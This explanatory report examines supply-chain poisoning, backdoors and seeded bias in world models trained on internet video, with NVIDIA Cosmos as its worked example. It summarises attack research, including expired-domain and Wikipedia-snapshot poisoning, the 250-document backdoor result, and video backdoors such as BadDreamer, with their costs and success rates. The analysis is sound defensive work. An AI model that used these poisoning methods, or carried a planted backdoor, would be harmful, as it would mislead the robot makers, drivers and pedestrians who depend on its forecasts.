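# Supply-chain risk in world models trained on internet video: inherited poisoning and bias, and controls on data and model origin

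## How a world model gets from internet video to its users

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to actions. For example, given a camera view of a kitchen table and a robot arm's plan to push a mug ten centimetres to the left, it forecasts the next few seconds, in which the mug slides along the table or drops off the edge. Robot makers, carmakers and researchers use such forecasts to train and test machines without damaging them. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford University policy brief (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in which they try out actions before taking them. The brief also contrasts world models with the language models behind chatbots, which predict what comes next in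 a text rather than what happens if somebody moves an object or opens a door.

Until recently, most world models covered one environment or task. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) contrasts these with foundation world models, which learn from broad video data and which many users then adapt. Training a foundation world model takes millions of hours of video and thousands of specialised chips, so most organisations that want a world model start from someone else's. These downstream users are at the end of a supply chain in which strangers upload videos, a large company trains a model on them, and a robot maker, for example, builds on the result. Supply-chain risk is the possibility that something planted or skewed early in that chain reaches the robot maker without its knowledge.

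### The parts of a world model

An encoder compresses each camera image into a latent state, a set of numbers that represents the scene. A dynamics model takes the latent state and a proposed action and predicts the next latent state. A controller uses these predictions to choose an action. In the kitchen, the encoder turns roughly a million pixels into numbers that capture, among other things, where the mug is and how close it is to the edge of the table. The dynamics model predicts how those numbers would change after a push from the right and after a grasp from above. The mug falls in the first prediction and stays on the table in the second, so the controller chooses the grasp.

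In *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, Parmar (2026) counts six layers in a full system and treats each as a target for attack. These layers add to the parts above a module that estimates reward, a loop that rolls predictions forward many steps, and a memory. The latent state is a particular problem because a person can't read it directly to see, for example, that it places a mug four centimetres from the edge. If the dynamics model has learned something false, the error can affect the robot's movements without ever appearing in a form that a person could check. Forecasts also build on earlier forecasts, so a mistake in an early step can make later ones wrong.

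Some world models include a controller, while others only generate video and leave the choice of action to the user. Parmar separates the two kinds because their dangers differ. An error in a model with a controller passes directly to the motors, while an error in a video-only model reaches whoever uses the video. Supply-chain poisoning is among his main concerns about video-only models.

### NVIDIA Cosmos, from raw footage to robot arm

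Cosmos is a family of foundation world models from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It makes a good worked example because NVIDIA publishes long technical reports with each release. In the first of them, *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), NVIDIA defines the model *W* in one line:

x̂(t+1) = W(x(0:t), c(t))

Here x(0:t) is the video so far, c(t) is a "perturbation", such as a robot's action or a text description, and x̂(t+1) is the predicted next observation.

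NVIDIA gathered about 20 million hours of raw video to train its world model, then processed the footage automatically. A neural network first finds the cuts between shots and splits each video there, so that the model does not learn that one scene can suddenly turn into another. Clips shorter than two seconds are discarded. One classifier then removes static footage and jerky hand-held footage, a quality model discards the worst 15 percent, and other filters remove clips with text laid over the picture and unwanted types such as animation and video games. NVIDIA also adjusts the mixture at this stage to include more clips of people handling objects and fewer landscapes.

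Another AI model then captions each clip. For the first Cosmos, this was an in-house version of VILA, a model that takes in images and produces text. It was given eight frames from each clip and wrote captions averaging 97 words. Finally, the pipeline removes duplicates. It represents each clip as a vector, sorts the vectors into 10,000 clusters, compares clips within each cluster, and keeps only the highest-resolution copy of any it classes as duplicates. This removed about 30 percent of the training data. Around 100 million clips remained for pretraining, the long first phase of training on broad material, and about 10 million for fine-tuning, a shorter phase on selected material.

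The mathematics of pretraining shows why the contents of those clips matter so much. NVIDIA gives the version used for the next generation of models in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025). Take a clip *x* and some random noise *ε*, and blend them in a proportion set by a number *t* between 0 and 1:

x(t) = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

The network *u* receives the blend, the number *t* and conditioning information *c*, such as the caption or a few opening frames. It has to predict the direction from clip to noise, ε − x, and training reduces the squared error:

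‖u(x(t), t, c) − (ε − x)‖²

Once trained, the network can run the process backwards and turn pure noise into video. During training, the correct answer comes from the clip itself, and the formula has no term for whether the clip is physically possible or its caption is true. If enough clips show mugs hovering in mid-air, predicting a hovering mug counts as correct.

NVIDIA has since repeated the process on larger collections. For Cosmos-Predict2.5, it tightened the filters so that only about 4 percent of clips passed, down from 30 percent. The latest generation, described in *Cosmos 3* (2026), was also trained on 767 million still images and handles sound and robot actions as well as video.

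| | Cosmos-Predict1 (January 2025) | Cosmos-Predict2.5 (November 2025) | Cosmos 3 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw video | 20 million hours | 35 million hours, in over 200 million videos | 3 billion videos |
| Clips for pretraining | about 100 million | about 200 million | 347.7 million |
| Captioning model | VILA (NVIDIA) | Qwen2.5-VL (Alibaba) | Qwen3-VL (Alibaba), fine-tuned by NVIDIA |
| Video encoder | NVIDIA's own | Wan2.1 (Alibaba) | Wan2.2 (Alibaba) |
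| Chips | 10,000 H100s for three months | efficiency figures for 4,096 H100s | 1,024 GB200s for the Nano model, 2,048 for Super |
| Origin of the video, in NVIDIA's words | proprietary datasets and "publicly available open-domain Internet videos" | proprietary datasets and "open internet platforms" | "diverse data sources" |

After training, NVIDIA publishes the checkpoints, the saved files of trained weights, under permissive licences. Downstream users can then train them further, as NVIDIA demonstrated by training its Cosmos3-Nano checkpoint on DROID, a public dataset of 76,000 recorded robot-arm movements, about 350 hours in total. The result is a robot policy that controls a physical arm. It takes in three camera views, the arm's current position and an instruction, and outputs the next 32 joint positions at 15 per second. NVIDIA reports that the policy ranked first on three robot benchmarks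 when the company submitted it. This last stage of training was tiny compared with the initial training on 3 billion videos.

NVIDIA has since added another step to the chain. Its *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (November 2026) turns Cosmos3-Nano into three interactive simulators, including one that generates matching views from several car cameras along with laser-scanner data. These checkpoints are also public, and a carmaker can adapt them again.

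NVIDIA also relies on components from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Nano and Super versions of Cosmos 3 start from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL model and use Alibaba's Wan2.2 video encoder. NVIDIA keeps the encoder frozen during training, so users receive it as Alibaba made it. There is no sign that either component contains anything harmful, but a carmaker that vets only NVIDIA leaves Alibaba's part of the supply chain unchecked.

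### Who can look at the weights, and who can look at the data

The descriptions in the last row of the table get vaguer as the collection gets bigger. In 2025 NVIDIA at least broke down the first Cosmos dataset by subject, including 20 percent nature, 16 percent hand motion and object manipulation, and 11 percent driving. None of the three descriptions includes which websites the pretraining video came from, who uploaded it or when it was collected. NVIDIA is far more specific about robot data. For Cosmos 3 it lists the public robot datasets and the number of episodes it took from each kind of robot.

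NVIDIA's releases follow the same pattern. Anyone can download the Cosmos 3 weights, the code, several synthetic datasets and a benchmark, but not the web video. Outsiders can therefore run experiments on the finished model but can't search the video it was trained on. NVIDIA can, and for the first Cosmos it built a search engine that finds matches for a phrase or a video across the whole training set. If a security researcher reported that someone had seeded the web with doctored clips of a certain stop sign, NVIDIA could search for them, but its users would have to ask NVIDIA.

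Other developers make different choices about what to release. In 2025, Google DeepMind unveiled Genie 3, which generates worlds that a user can walk around in, but did not release its weights, so outsiders could inspect neither the model nor its data. They could still observe its behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues note that its worlds stayed coherent for only a few minutes at that release. Meta published the weights of V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts latent states rather than every pixel. V-JEPA 2 is therefore closer to Cosmos, since outsiders can examine its weights but know its training collection mostly by its size. Chatellier (2026), in *Data-hungry World Models*, written for the research lab of the French data-protection authority CNIL, puts that size at over a million hours and complains that developers of world models do not always define their sources clearly.

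Chatellier is concerned about scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. He reports that Yann LeCun, the researcher most associated with the V-JEPA approach, recommends platforms such as YouTube because their videos are "easy to obtain" and "public", and he marks "public" with a *sic*. In guidance that Chatellier applies to video, CNIL warns that scraped material may be subject to intellectual property rights or may require the consent of the people in it, and that those people will struggle to have it erased. These privacy and copyright problems also affect security. Until disclosure is required, developers decide how much to reveal about their sources, and naming those sources may give evidence to people who want to sue. Developers therefore have a reason to stay vague, which stops downstream users from checking where the data came from.

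### Four uses of a released model

The harm a bad world model can do depends on what people use it for. In *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*, NVIDIA described the main uses and said it had no results yet for any of them, though some results have appeared since.

The most developed use is making synthetic training data. A robot maker records a few demonstrations, and the world model turns them into many more by changing the look of the scene. NVIDIA tested this with a model it built on Cosmos-Predict2.5, starting from 100 recordings of a person steering a two-armed robot to put an apple in a bowl. The model produced five altered versions of each recording, with new colours, tablecloths, lighting and backgrounds. NVIDIA then trained three policies and tried each one 30 times across ten table set-ups, nine of them new. The policy trained on the plain recordings succeeded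 once, the one trained with ordinary image changes, such as altered brightness or added noise, succeeded 5 times, and the one trained on generated video succeeded 24 times. The test was small and NVIDIA ran it on its own product, but the gap is hard to attribute to chance, and it explains why people want generated training data.

In that experiment, only the pictures changed, and the recorded arm movements stayed the same. If the model draws the wrong picture, the robot learns to make a real movement in response to a scene that does not match it. Nobody will watch all of the thousands of generated clips, so the robot's developers have to trust the model to draw them correctly.

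Developers can also use a world model to train a policy in imagined futures. The policy tries actions, the world model predicts the consequences, and a reward model scores them, so the policy improves without acting in the real environment. Parmar credits a 2018 demonstration by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with bringing this method into modern deep learning. Their agent practised inside the "dream" of its own world model, then applied what it had learned in the real environment. A policy trained this way learns whatever actions score well in the world model, including those that score well only because the model is wrong. Developers can also skip this training and turn the world model's own weights into the policy, as NVIDIA did with DROID. The downstream user then inherits the model's weights as well as its output.

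Planning happens while the machine is running. The system proposes several sequences of actions, forecasts each, scores the outcomes and carries out the best one, often repeating the process after every step. NVIDIA notes that the accuracy of the world model limits how well planning can work. Planning is also an attacker's most immediate route to a physical effect. For example, a forecast that wrongly shows an empty lane can cause a car to change lanes within seconds.

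Finally, a world model can test other systems. Engineers connect a driving policy to a simulated street and see whether it crashes. This saves money, and NVIDIA suggests using world models to rule out weak policies early and saving physical trials for the promising ones. But in *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI*, NVIDIA writes that the value of its simulators for policies needs separate validation, with a policy and the simulator responding to each other in a loop. Zhang and colleagues worry most about this kind of dependence. They argue that an error in a world model can look flawless, and that every system trained inside the model and every certification that relies on it takes on the error without anyone noticing.

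Testing deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because it is supposed to catch the other failures. A company might generate training data with one world model and then test the resulting policy in a simulator derived from the same checkpoint. If the checkpoint predicts pedestrian behavior incorrectly, the policy learns the error and the simulator repeats it, so a dangerous car gets a good score. No source here reports such a case, but the Cosmos family offers both functions from one base model, so a company could easily end up with this arrangement.

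### Poisoning, backdoors and seeded bias

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, someone might upload thousands of doctored videos in which mugs float off tables, hoping that a developer will collect them for training.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as an object, pattern or condition, is present. For example, a model might predict falling mugs correctly except when there is a red sticker on the table. In a hypothetical scenario from Parmar, a company uses a foundation world model to plan its purchasing, and an attacker with access to the pretraining data has made one supplier's logo a trigger. Whenever the logo appears, the model forecasts low costs and reliable deliveries, so the company keeps ordering from that supplier. Ordinary testing doesn't find the backdoor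 because the model forecasts correctly for every other supplier.

A seeded bias is a lasting skew that somebody puts into a model through its training data and that needs no trigger. For example, somebody could arrange the data so that a driving model always predicts that pedestrians will step back from the kerb. The same skew can arise by accident if the collection happens to contain few pedestrians who do not step back. The resulting model is the same either way, and downstream users often cannot tell which happened.

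An attacker can also change the finished weights directly, without altering the training data. The resulting backdoor may behave just like one from poisoned video, but the defences differ. Checking that a file is identical to the one the developer released can expose tampering after release, but it can't detect poisoning that happened earlier.

Using Cosmos as the map, there are five places where trouble can get in.

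1. **Source video.** Anyone who can upload to a site that a developer collects from can try. NVIDIA's filters are strict, but the ones it describes select for picture quality, motion and subject matter. A doctored clip that is sharp, steady and free of overlaid text has the qualities they reward.
2. **Curation.** Whoever controls the filters controls the proportions of the world that the model learns from. One captioning model describes hundreds of millions of clips, so a single fault in it repeats at the same scale. Even the sensible rule of keeping the highest-resolution duplicate might help an attacker, who could re-upload an altered copy of a popular video at a higher resolution and hope that it displaces the original. That last possibility is an inference from NVIDIA's description, and nobody has reported it happening.
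3. **Weights.** An insider can alter the model during training or just before release. A component from another company, such as the frozen Wan2.2 encoder, can bring in a problem that nobody at the developer put there.
4. **Redistribution.** People compress, merge and fine-tune open models and upload the results under similar names. A user who downloads one of these has to trust the person who made the copy as well as the original developer.
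5. **The user's own data.** Fine-tuning sets are small. NVIDIA's apple-and-bowl policy started from 100 recordings, so five bad ones would make up a twentieth of the set. Many users also rely on outside datasets, because recordings that pair video with robot actions are scarce and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, nobody can scrape them from the web. Researchers have already attacked Cosmos-Predict2.5 with demonstrations that look harmless until the world model processes them.

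It would be difficult for an attacker to supply a noticeable share of 3 billion videos, though an attack that uses a rare trigger may not need one. The robot portion of the Cosmos 3 action data is only about 5,400 hours, all from open datasets. If an attacker could contribute to one of those datasets, the same amount of poisoned data would make up a much larger share of the robot data.

### Do downstream users inherit the problem?

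Parmar sorts attackers into five profiles by their access, knowledge and goals. These include the white-box attacker, who can access the whole system, including its weights. The grey-box attacker can send queries and knows part of the design, while the black-box attacker can only influence inputs such as sensors and data feeds. The insider works within the training pipeline, knows everything about it, and aims to plant backdoors or cause lasting damage by poisoning batches and tampering with checkpoints.

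The fifth is the supply-chain attacker, who can reach the pretraining data or an upstream model provider but has only partial knowledge of the target. Parmar gives this attacker the goal of building a bias into the foundation model, mainly by seeding the web with poisoned data. This profile is too narrow, because the attacker in his own logo scenario plants a backdoor through the pretraining data, and an upstream provider is well placed to supply tampered weights. If the profile includes these attacks, the supply-chain attacker can produce any of the faults in the previous section without needing to know who the victims will be.

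Parmar's central claim about this attacker is that foundation world models trained on internet video may carry what somebody seeded there, and that downstream users inherit the vulnerability. He supports it with a measure he calls representational risk:

R(θ, D) = E[ D_TV( P*(·|s,a), P_θ(·|s,a) ) ]

For a situation *s* and an action *a*, P* gives the true probabilities of what happens next and P_θ gives the model's. D_TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula averages that distance over *D*, the situations a user meets. A model can score well on common situations and badly on rare ones, and injuries often happen in the rare ones. Parmar argues that no fine-tuning dataset can cover every rare situation, so a defect from pretraining will survive in some situation that fine-tuning didn't cover.

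NVIDIA's own practice gives this some support. When it fine-tuned separate versions of Cosmos-Predict2.5 for driving, robotics and other fields, general performance fell only slightly. When it specialises Cosmos 3 for video generation, it mixes in some of the original pretraining clips to preserve the model's broader knowledge. Developers start from somebody else's model because they want to keep what it learned in pretraining. If that includes a hidden response to a rare sticker, fine-tuning on 350 hours of robot-arm footage with no stickers in it provides little training signal to remove it.

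Parmar makes the stronger claim that downstream work cannot reliably repair such defects. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may damage a backdoor by accident, or it may leave the backdoor intact in a robot that will never meet the trigger. Parmar disturbed a single input to a small network with random weights and measured how far the error spread. At the first step, the error was 2.26 times that in a comparable model without memory. In a test checkpoint of DreamerV3, a well-known world model, the corresponding figure was about 0.03. He did not poison any training data or fine-tune a poisoned model, so his experiments do not help to decide between the two outcomes of fine-tuning. For world models, his paper makes inheritance plausible but does not demonstrate it. Demonstrating it would require planting a fault in a foundation world model, adapting the model the way a robot maker would,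 and finding that the fault still works.

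## Planting poisoned material in web-scraped training data

Downstream users can inherit a planted fault only if someone first gets it into the training data. For years, researchers assumed this step was easy, giving a hypothetical attacker control of some share of a dataset and studying the damage to the model. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined datasets that people were downloading, including image collections and Wikipedia, and concluded that an outsider with little money could alter both.

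### Links whose content changes

Many large image datasets contain web addresses instead of images. LAION-5B, for example, consists of five billion addresses with a caption for each, and anyone training on it must download the images. The publishers don't supply copies because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. A downloaded image may therefore differ from the one that was at that address when the publishers made the list. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning.

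The cheapest way to poison a web-scraped dataset is to buy expired domains. Website owners lease their domain names, and when they stop paying, anyone can take over the lease and serve new images from the old addresses, while the captions in the dataset stay the same. Carlini and colleagues priced the available domains and found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because collecting its addresses had taken nearly a year and some domains had already lapsed. Control of 0.1 percent of it would have cost less than $1,000.

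The attack works only if people are still downloading the datasets. To check, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already tried the attack, and found none.

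They then tested whether such small amounts do harm. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of it, and trained a model that matches images to text. Attacks meant to make the model mislabel one chosen image worked 60 percent of the time, and attacks meant to make a common safety filter flag a chosen image as sexual content worked more than 90 percent of the time. Both attacks target particular images, which is less ambitious than planting a backdoor that works in any scene.

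### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but people train models on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps whatever was on a page when it was copied. An attacker who knows when a page will be copied can edit it just beforehand, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

The snapshot program copies English Wikipedia twice a month, working through the articles in order at a steady pace, so the researchers could usually predict when it would copy a given article to within about 30 minutes. From this timing and the fact that roughly a third of reversions take longer than an hour, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 percent of the articles in a snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that bans and rate limits would keep a real attacker well below that figure. Of the 35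 other language editions they examined, 22 were more exposed than the English one.

### Lists of video IDs

Most datasets that pair video with text draw on YouTube, according to *Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022), a survey of models that learn from pictures and text together. These datasets typically identify each video by its YouTube ID. The $60 attack doesn't transfer because an ID, unlike a domain name, can't be leased after its owner lets it lapse. YouTube also gives every new upload a new ID, so even the original uploader can't substitute a different video under an existing ID. The uploader can still trim the video, delete it or rewrite its title and description. An attacker who takes over an established channel gains the same limited powers.

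Some video datasets instead point to files on ordinary websites. For those, the expired-domain attack should work just as it does for images.

Frontrunning matters less for video. A Wikipedia vandal has to hurry because other people can undo the edit, whereas someone who uploads a video to their own channel controls it until the platform removes it. The hard part is getting a developer to collect the video. Carlini's attacker could read the published list and buy addresses on it, but NVIDIA has not published the list of videos used to train Cosmos. NVIDIA also collects the footage itself, so changing a video after collection has no effect on the released model.

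All of this is inference from how the platforms work, since Carlini and colleagues tested no video lists. If it is right, an outsider who wants to poison a video model has to upload a lot of material without knowing whether any of it will end up in the training data. The number of uploads needed depends on how many poisoned examples the model needs and what share of them gets through the developer's filters.

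### The 250 documents

For language models, researchers have measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Most earlier work assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. This would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch.

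The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Half of them trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half, all at the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that amount, to test whether extra clean text dilutes the poison. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor was harmless and would make a model write gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise.

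The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. Text is already visibly degraded at a rise of 50, and the perplexity of the poisoned models' output rose by more than 200.

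Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, in which a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switches from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. The same was true when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

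The study did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The study tested only simple behaviours and leaves open whether complicated ones need more examples. The researchers also placed the poisoned documents in the training set themselves, so the result doesn't establish how many an attacker would have to publish.

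### What survives crawling and filtering

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, took up that missing part. Their attacker posts comments on other people's web pages and hopes that they end up in a language model's training data. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the chances of getting through each stage:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

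The researchers estimated these chances using Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Comments appeared on 3.4 percent of the pages. When the researchers replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of pages, the software that extracts plain text kept 71.9 percent of the poisoned comments. Only 5.5 percent of the resulting pages then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 percent.

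At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages chosen at random, or about 6,300 by the same figures if they skipped pages without comments. These estimates understate the difficulty in one respect. In a larger sample, only about 23 percent of the pages with comments let people post without an account. The researchers did not post on any real website, and they could not see whether sites had defences against automated posting.

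Graf and colleagues use 250 pages as their target because 250 poisoned documents were enough for Souly and colleagues to plant a backdoor. However, Souly's documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, many of them gibberish, while the comments averaged 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 pages with one short comment each would plant the same backdoor.

Graf and colleagues did train models on poisoned comments, but their goal was to promote one company over a rival. The comments praised, for example, Citroën over Renault, and the researchers measured how often the model preferred statements that favoured the promoted company. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the preference rose from 52.5 to 63.7 percent when poison made up 0.001 percent of the tokens, or roughly ten thousand comments. At 0.1 percent it reached 71.5 percent. Training the model to follow instructions then removed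 most of the effect, leaving the preference at 54.0 percent, compared with 51.3 percent for a clean model.

How an attacker plants material matters as much as how much they plant. The researchers also examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no advertisers' text, because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page. An attacker could therefore buy adverts without getting any text into the dataset. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. In one test of this practice, 65 percent of the planted opinions survived, but only 1 percent of the gibberish did. The trigger in another attack survived in 6.7 percent of documents.

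### Backdoors in video generators

*BadVideo* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attack on video models, which targets those that turn a written prompt into a video. The researchers fine-tuned two finished models, LaVie and Open-Sora, on 1,000 clips, 200 of which they had poisoned. When a prompt contained a trigger, the model produced the requested scene with added content that developed over time. For example, half of an offensive word appeared early in the video and the other half later, so that no single frame contained the whole word.

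Human viewers found the planted content in 80 to 94 percent of the triggered videos, depending on the model and the type of content. Making the 200 clips cost about $6 in computing time. The backdoor still worked more than 80 percent of the time after further fine-tuning on clean clips.

Wang and colleagues got these impressive numbers by assuming that a user hands the fine-tuning to a dishonest contractor, who chooses all the data and can repeat it as often as necessary, here 200 times. Someone who uploads videos to the open web controls neither the choice of data nor the number of repetitions. LaVie and Open-Sora are also not world models in the usual sense, because they take no actions as input.

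Two studies from 2026 attack world models. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) poisoned about 1,400 of the short clips used to fine-tune a driving model, or 5 percent. It inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the opening frames and left the following frames unchanged, with no rider. The model learned that such riders vanish, and in 92.5 percent of tests with the rider, its predicted future contained no rider. Unlike the contractor in BadVideo, this attacker only has to add data.

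*BadAction* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a sequence of camera movements as the trigger. In 91 percent of tests, the video froze after the sequence and stopped responding to the user's commands. The attacker again controlled the fine-tuning, and poisoned 37.5 percent of a very small dataset. The backdoored model's ordinary videos also got worse. Their Fréchet video distance, a standard measure of error, rose from 346 to 759, so a user who compared the model with a clean version might well notice.

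All three attacks happen during fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons the large-scale pretraining of a video model, whether a world model or an ordinary generator.

| Study | Model and training stage | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Image-text model, trained from scratch | 1,000 images | 0.00025% | 60% or over 90% success, depending on the aim |
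| Souly and colleagues | 13-billion-parameter language model, pretraining | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Wang and colleagues | Text-to-video models, fine-tuning | 200 clips | 20% | 80–94% success, judged by people |
| Shuai and colleagues | Driving world model, fine-tuning | About 1,400 clips | 5% | Rider missing from 92.5% of predictions |
| Wu and colleagues | Interactive world model, fine-tuning | About 38 clips | 37.5% | Video freezes in 91% of tests |

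### A count or a share of 100 million clips

The first Cosmos model was pretrained on about 100 million clips. If 250 poisoned clips are enough to compromise a video model, whatever the size of its dataset, an attacker needs 1 clip in 400,000. If the attacker instead needs 0.01 percent of the dataset, a figure common in earlier work on image-text models, that means 10,000 clips. The gap between the two estimates widens as datasets grow. Cosmos 3 was pretrained on 347.7 million clips, and 0.01 percent of that is almost 35,000.

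A determined uploader might be able to reach either number. For Cosmos-Predict2.5, NVIDIA collected just over 200 million videos and kept about 200 million clips, or about one clip per video on average. If planted videos yielded clips at the same rate, planting 250 clips would take about 250 collected videos. The number of uploads needed also depends on the chance that a developer collects a given upload. HalfLife gives an estimate of this kind for web comments, but nobody has one for video.

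The figure of 250 may not hold outside text. A few seconds of video is a different kind of training example from a document of 1,680 tokens, and there is no obvious way to convert between them. Models can also learn to produce gibberish easily, since any nonsense will do. To make a mug float only when a red sticker is on the table, a model has to learn a particular false movement and render it convincingly from many angles.

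Souly and colleagues found that poisoned examples were less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn a backdoor. If so, the number of poisoned clips an attacker needs would depend on batch size and on how often training repeats each clip, both of which differ between video and language models.

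The fixed share of 0.01 percent also has a weak basis. It comes partly from experiments on about 3 million images, where it amounts to 300 images. Carlini and colleagues later succeeded with 1,000 poisoned images out of about 400 million, which is about three times as many poisoned images in a dataset more than 100 times larger. This hints that for images, too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, although the earlier attacker could also write the captions, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

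Researchers could settle this for video by keeping the number of poisoned clips fixed, increasing the amount of clean video and checking whether the backdoor still forms. Wang and colleagues varied the poisoned share between 5 and 30 percent, but only within a set of 1,000 clips, which is too narrow a range to separate the two possibilities. A proper test would require pretraining several video models from scratch. Nobody has published one, probably because of the expense.

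### Filters and machine-written captions

Developers filter the video they collect before training on it, and some of their ordinary quality checks would stop known attacks by accident. NVIDIA's pipeline discards static footage, so it might well discard the poisoned clips in BadAction, which freeze partway through. It also removes near-duplicates, which would thin out an attack that relied on hundreds of similar clips. Software that splits a video wherever the picture changes abruptly could put the footage before and after a planted event into separate, harmless clips.

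Other clips would probably pass NVIDIA's filters. The rider in BadDreamer occupies a small part of an otherwise genuine street scene, and the frames that follow are untouched. Nobody has run these poisoned clips through a pipeline like NVIDIA's, so all of these predictions need testing.

Many attacks on image and video models depend on captions. BadVideo puts its trigger in the written prompt, so the poisoned clips need captions that contain it. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes an attack on image-text models that changes only the captions, pairing an image of one thing with a description of another. An uploader can plant such captions when a developer trains on titles and descriptions. But NVIDIA uses another AI model to write captions from the frames, so a meaningless trigger word in a video's title is unlikely to appear in them. Similarly, few of the artificial triggers survived the rewriting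 test by Graf and colleagues.

Machine captioning doesn't protect against poison in the video itself. If a clip shows a mug floating off a table, an accurate captioner describes exactly that, and the false event enters training with a matching caption. A captioner can also miss the poisoned content. The captioner for the first Cosmos received eight frames per clip. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o eight frames from each backdoored video and warned it that harmful content might unfold over time, it caught 25 percent of the videos. With 16 frames, it caught 52 percent. The captioner in a training pipeline gets no such warning, because its job is to describe the scene.

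On balance, this favours attacks that use visible objects over those that use hidden words. If the captioner names a distinctive object every time it appears, that name might also become a written trigger.

### Testing the supplier-logo scenario

Parmar's hypothetical company has a world model that favours one supplier whenever that supplier's logo appears. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, divides a world-model backdoor into five phases: implantation, dormancy, activation, expression and reinforcement. Parmar's scenario is much more plausible in some of these phases than in others.

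**Implantation.** Parmar assumes the attacker has access to the pretraining data pipeline. This is an insider attack, because someone with that access can bypass the filters and write the captions. An outsider would have to get enough poisoned clips scraped into the dataset, and as the arithmetic above shows, nobody knows how many are enough.

A logo is a plausible trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), researchers pasted a small patch onto images from one category and trained a model without labels, which came to associate the patch with that category. They thought this happened because the training method rewarded the model for matching two altered copies of the same image, which a rigid patch makes easy. They expected methods without such matching to resist the attack. Cosmos learns by removing noise from video, so their result may not apply to it. BadDreamer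 is a closer comparison because its trigger is a visible object and its model predicts video.

Unlike an invented phrase, a real logo also appears in unpoisoned footage, on vans, boxes and shopfronts, and the model learns from every such clip that nothing unusual follows. The attacker's clips have to outweigh these, which may push the number needed well above any fixed minimum.

A bigger problem is that the model is supposed to forecast low costs and reliable deliveries, but neither is visible in a few seconds of video. A clip of a box arriving undamaged can't easily show that the box was cheap or that the next 50 will be on time. The company would have to teach the model about prices during fine-tuning, using its own records, and the planted association would have to carry over from pictures of boxes to forecasts of costs. None of the experiments above shows anything like that.

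**Dormancy.** The backdoor must then survive the company's fine-tuning. BadVideo's backdoor survived clean fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning used similar clips and the same task. In language models, later training weakened the German backdoor and removed most of the preference for Citroën. Fine-tuning a video model to simulate purchasing is a much bigger change than any of these. The company's records presumably also include the supplier's real prices and late deliveries, perhaps next to its logo, which would directly counter the false association.

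The evidence for activation and expression is good. The trigger only has to appear in a catalogue image, where one would expect a supplier's logo. A false forecast can also mislead a system that nobody has tampered with. Shuai and colleagues connected their poisoned driving model to a separate path-planning module trained only on clean examples. In 86.2 percent of tests, the rider disappeared from the forecast and the module kept driving when it should have slowed or stopped. Parmar is also right that ordinary evaluation could miss the fault, because the poisoned driving model did about as well as a clean one when no rider was present.

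In the reinforcement phase, the system stores the result of the attack as normal experience and learns from it. That could happen if the company trained later models on its own forecasts. But a manager who compares the forecasts with purchasing invoices and delivery dates will eventually see that one supplier keeps falling short. A car can drive into a rider before anyone has had time to notice a pattern of errors.

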